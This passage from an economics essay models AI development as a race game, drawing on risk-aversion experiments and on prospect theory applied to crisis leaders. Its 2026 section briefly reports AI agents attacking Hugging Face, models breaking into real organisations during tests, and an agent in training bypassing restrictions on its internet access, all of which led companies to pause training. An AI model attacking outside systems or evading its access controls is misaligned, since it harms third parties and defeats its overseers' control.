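The row player's choices are harder to explain. In equilibrium, a risk-neutral row player would choose the safe action 53% of the time. At gamma = 0.44 this also falls, to 37%, because the row player's equilibrium probabilities are the ones that keep the other player indifferent. The students chose it 47% of the time. Goeree and colleagues get a good fit by adding mistakes to the model. Players usually choose the better action but sometimes don't, and each takes the other's mistakes into account. They estimate gamma at 0.44 for this game, and at 0.42 and 0.43 for two earlier sets of experiments.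 The same students' choices between lotteries gave an estimate of 0.31.

The estimates are impressively consistent, but one of the earlier experiments suggests that gamma measures more than the curvature of utility. In that experiment, Jack Ochs paid people in lottery tickets for a fixed prize. Each ticket adds the same probability of winning the same prize, so someone who obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms should value each ticket equally, however cautious she is about money. Gamma should therefore have been about 0, but the estimate was 0.42. Goeree and colleagues conclude that the tickets failed to make people risk-neutral. This fits the view that people depart from expected utility, although a dislike of low scores would produce much the same result.

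These estimates don't carry over to catastrophes. In the earlier example where victory multiplies wealth by ten and the catastrophe leaves 0.01, gamma = 0.43 gives a q* of about 75%. I doubt that many of these students would accept a 75% chance of ruin for a 25% chance of becoming ten times richer.

Part of the problem is that the estimates treat the money in the experiment as the student's entire wealth. With gamma at 0.43, an even chance of $4 or nothing is worth only about $1.19 to her. If she also counted $10,000 of savings, gamma would have to be above 4,000 to produce the same caution, and she would then refuse almost any gamble with a serious loss. Small-stakes experiments are useful for studying how people respond to thresholds, announcements and one another's mistakes. They provide almost no evidence about D, because the worst outcome is losing money that the experimenter provided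 an hour earlier.

### Leaders in crises

Political scientists often explain a crisis by saying that one leader was averse to risk and another was not. Barry O'Neill (2001), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, criticised this use of the term. A risk-averse person prefers receiving a lottery's average outcome for certain to playing the lottery, so the term requires outcomes measured in units that we can average, such as dollars, which security and prestige lack.

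Even when the stake is territory, whether a leader counts as risk-averse depends on how the territory is measured. Suppose she is indifferent between getting half of a province for certain and an even chance of all or none of it. She is risk-neutral if we measure in land. If we measure in people, the same preference makes her risk-seeking when 80% of the population lives in the half she could have for certain, because she values a gamble that averages 50% of the population as much as a certain 80%. It makes her risk-averse when only 20% live there.

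O'Neill's criticism does not affect q*, because q* is a probability and needs no units. We can say that one leader would accept a 10% risk of ruin for victory and another only 2%. We would need a scale for victory to say that the second leader accepts less risk because their utility function is more concave.

Many studies of leaders use prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often the status quo. They dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, and they will gamble to avoid a loss when they would not gamble for a gain. In a 1992 version, a gain of x is worth x^0.88 and a loss of x is worth −2.25 × x^0.88.

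We can illustrate the possible effect on a race by treating the earlier W = 10 and D = 90 as quantities instead of utilities and leaving out the theory's adjustments to probabilities. A leader whose reference point is the status quo will build alone at a risk of up to 6.0%. If she already regards victory as hers, pausing is a loss of 10, and she will accept a risk of up to 13.2%. A country that has been ahead for years might therefore take more risk to keep its lead than it would have taken to gain it.

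Barbara Farnham (1992) used prospect theory to explain Franklin Roosevelt's change of course during the Munich crisis of 1938. Rose McDermott (1998), in *Risk-Taking in International Politics*, argued that Jimmy Carter approved the risky 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran because he saw his losses mounting, whereas Dwight Eisenhower, in a stronger position, avoided risk over Suez in 1956. Jeffrey Taliaferro (2004), in *Balancing Risks*, found that great powers intervened in distant regions more to avoid losses than to make gains. Mark Haas (2001) applied the theory to the Cuban missile crisis and thought it explained the leaders' choices better than expected utility did.

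These accounts are plausible, but the evidence for them is not strong. A historian has to infer the reference point from the same records that describe the decision, and may conclude that a leader felt she was losing only because she gambled. Jack Levy, a political scientist who helped introduce the theory to the field, raised this difficulty. A leader who maximised expected utility would also gamble if she thought waiting would be disastrous.

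We can infer little about D from Kennedy's behaviour over Cuba. He later said that the odds of the Soviets going to war had seemed to him "somewhere between one out of three and even". But he also thought doing nothing was dangerous, since the missiles would have stayed in Cuba and he expected further confrontations. If doing nothing had been safe and a blockade had carried a one-in-three risk of nuclear war, his choice of the blockade would imply that D/W was at most 2. As with Compton, we would need his estimate of the danger of each option.

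### AI companies in 2026

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh take the exchange to suggest that each firm would like to slow down if its rivals did the same.

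If the two men were sincere, their companies are not in a Deadlock. We cannot tell from their answers whether the game is a Stag Hunt or a Prisoner's Dilemma, because players in both prefer mutual pausing to mutual racing. That depends on whether Google would keep its own pause once everyone else had paused, and the interviewer asked Hassabis only what he would advocate. At a 10% risk, a company would keep its pause only if its D/W were above 9. If defeat is as bad as victory is good, it would prefer a joint pause at any D above 0.

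Semafor (February 2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is consistent with what Amodei said at Davos a month earlier, and with what we would expect from a player in a Stag Hunt who doesn't trust the others.

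In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for companies to "pace the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Musk soon supported the idea, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to help. They also cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic launched a new model (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, September 2026). The essay could still be sincere, since someone who would stop only if others did will keep going until they do. But supporting the idea required little sacrifice, so a company with any value of D could have done it.

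The training pauses cost the companies more. In July, OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (September 2026), says that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had also found its models breaking into real organisations during tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, August 2026) says that the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

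OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* a much broader pause that also covered evaluations and other uses of the most capable models with tools. Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Cancelling a nearly finished product is probably the most expensive of these decisions.

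In the simplest race game, a side that expects its rival to build never gains by stopping, so the pauses contradict that model, though not models in which the payoff is profit. If top-speed development raises a firm's profits by 40% a year, as in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two weeks of it raise profits by about 1.5%. A risk-neutral firm would give that up to avoid a 1.5% chance of losing its business. All the pauses followed incidents in which a company's agents attacked other companies, which could expose it to lawsuits, regulatory action and the loss of customers. The pauses are good evidence that the companies will give up profit to avoid their own losses, but much weaker evidence about how they value a catastrophe that everyone shares.

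The US government has since acted too, but neither of its steps gives a company much assurance that its rivals would stop if it stopped. On 29 September six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with Donald Trump on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). In early October Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (October 2026).

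### One decision, four explanations

A company might build a dangerous technology because it thinks the risk is low, cares little about the catastrophe, is protected by limited liability, or expects its rival to build anyway. The table shows how much better or worse building is than pausing in the race game with W = 10 and L = −4, given the company's belief about its rival.

| Company | Estimate of q | Loss it counts | Chance that the rival pauses | Gain from building |
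|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20% | 90 | 60% | −3.76 |
| Thinks the risk is low | 5% | 90 | 60% | 5.66 |
| Cares little about the catastrophe | 20% | 10 | 60% | 5.84 |
| Would owe 90 but has assets of 10 | 20% | 10 | 60% | 5.84 |
| Distrusts its rival | 20% | 90 | 20% | 2.48 |

Only the cautious company pauses. The other four build, so an observer who saw only their actions could not tell them apart. Public statements do little to distinguish them. Polborn cites a 2023 survey at a Yale meeting of chief executives in which 42% said AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years, but "could" is compatible with almost any q. In the same year, an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Musk signed it and founded an AI company, xAI. His reasons for founding it might have been any of those in the table, except perhaps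 a low estimate of the risk.

To find out whether a company thinks the risk is low, we could ask it to publish an estimate. PC Gamer reports that the physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system. He wants several companies to agree on the method, which would make it harder for each to pick a convenient figure. Compton's own figure, which inspired the name, seems to have had no calculation behind it. A company's estimate would be more convincing if the company also used it in decisions that cost money, such as how much insurance to buy.

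A company's response to a rival's pause would show whether it was building out of distrust. If outside inspectors could confirm the pause, the distrustful company in the table would sharply raise its 20% estimate that the rival stops, and would pause too. The other three builders would continue even if they were certain that the rival had stopped. OpenAI's pauses were not a good test, because they were temporary responses to its own accidents, and Anthropic was dealing with similar accidents at about the same time.

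It is harder to find out how large a loss, D, a company assigns to the catastrophe, because D cancels out of the decision to build when the rival is building. But D still affects how much the company values spending on safety. When both sides build, cutting the shared risk by one percentage point is worth 0.93 to a company with a D of 90 and 0.13 to one with a D of 10, whatever the company thinks the total risk is. We could therefore learn about D, even during a race, from how much a company spends on safety work that it believes will reduce the shared risk. This would be difficult because we would need to know how much the company expects the spending to reduce the risk, and to exclude work it would do anyway to please customers.

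Limited liability makes a company spend as little on safety as indifference to catastrophe does, so to tell them apart we would need to see how the company responds when its finances change. If the assets of a company shielded by limited liability grew from 10 to 90 while the prize stayed the same, it would have to count the whole loss it might owe, and it would pause. An indifferent company that expected no claims would keep building. This test works only for disasters that leave someone to sue. For extinction, better evidence would be what executives choose when their own lives are at stake and no rival is involved, but hardly any have faced such a choice in public.
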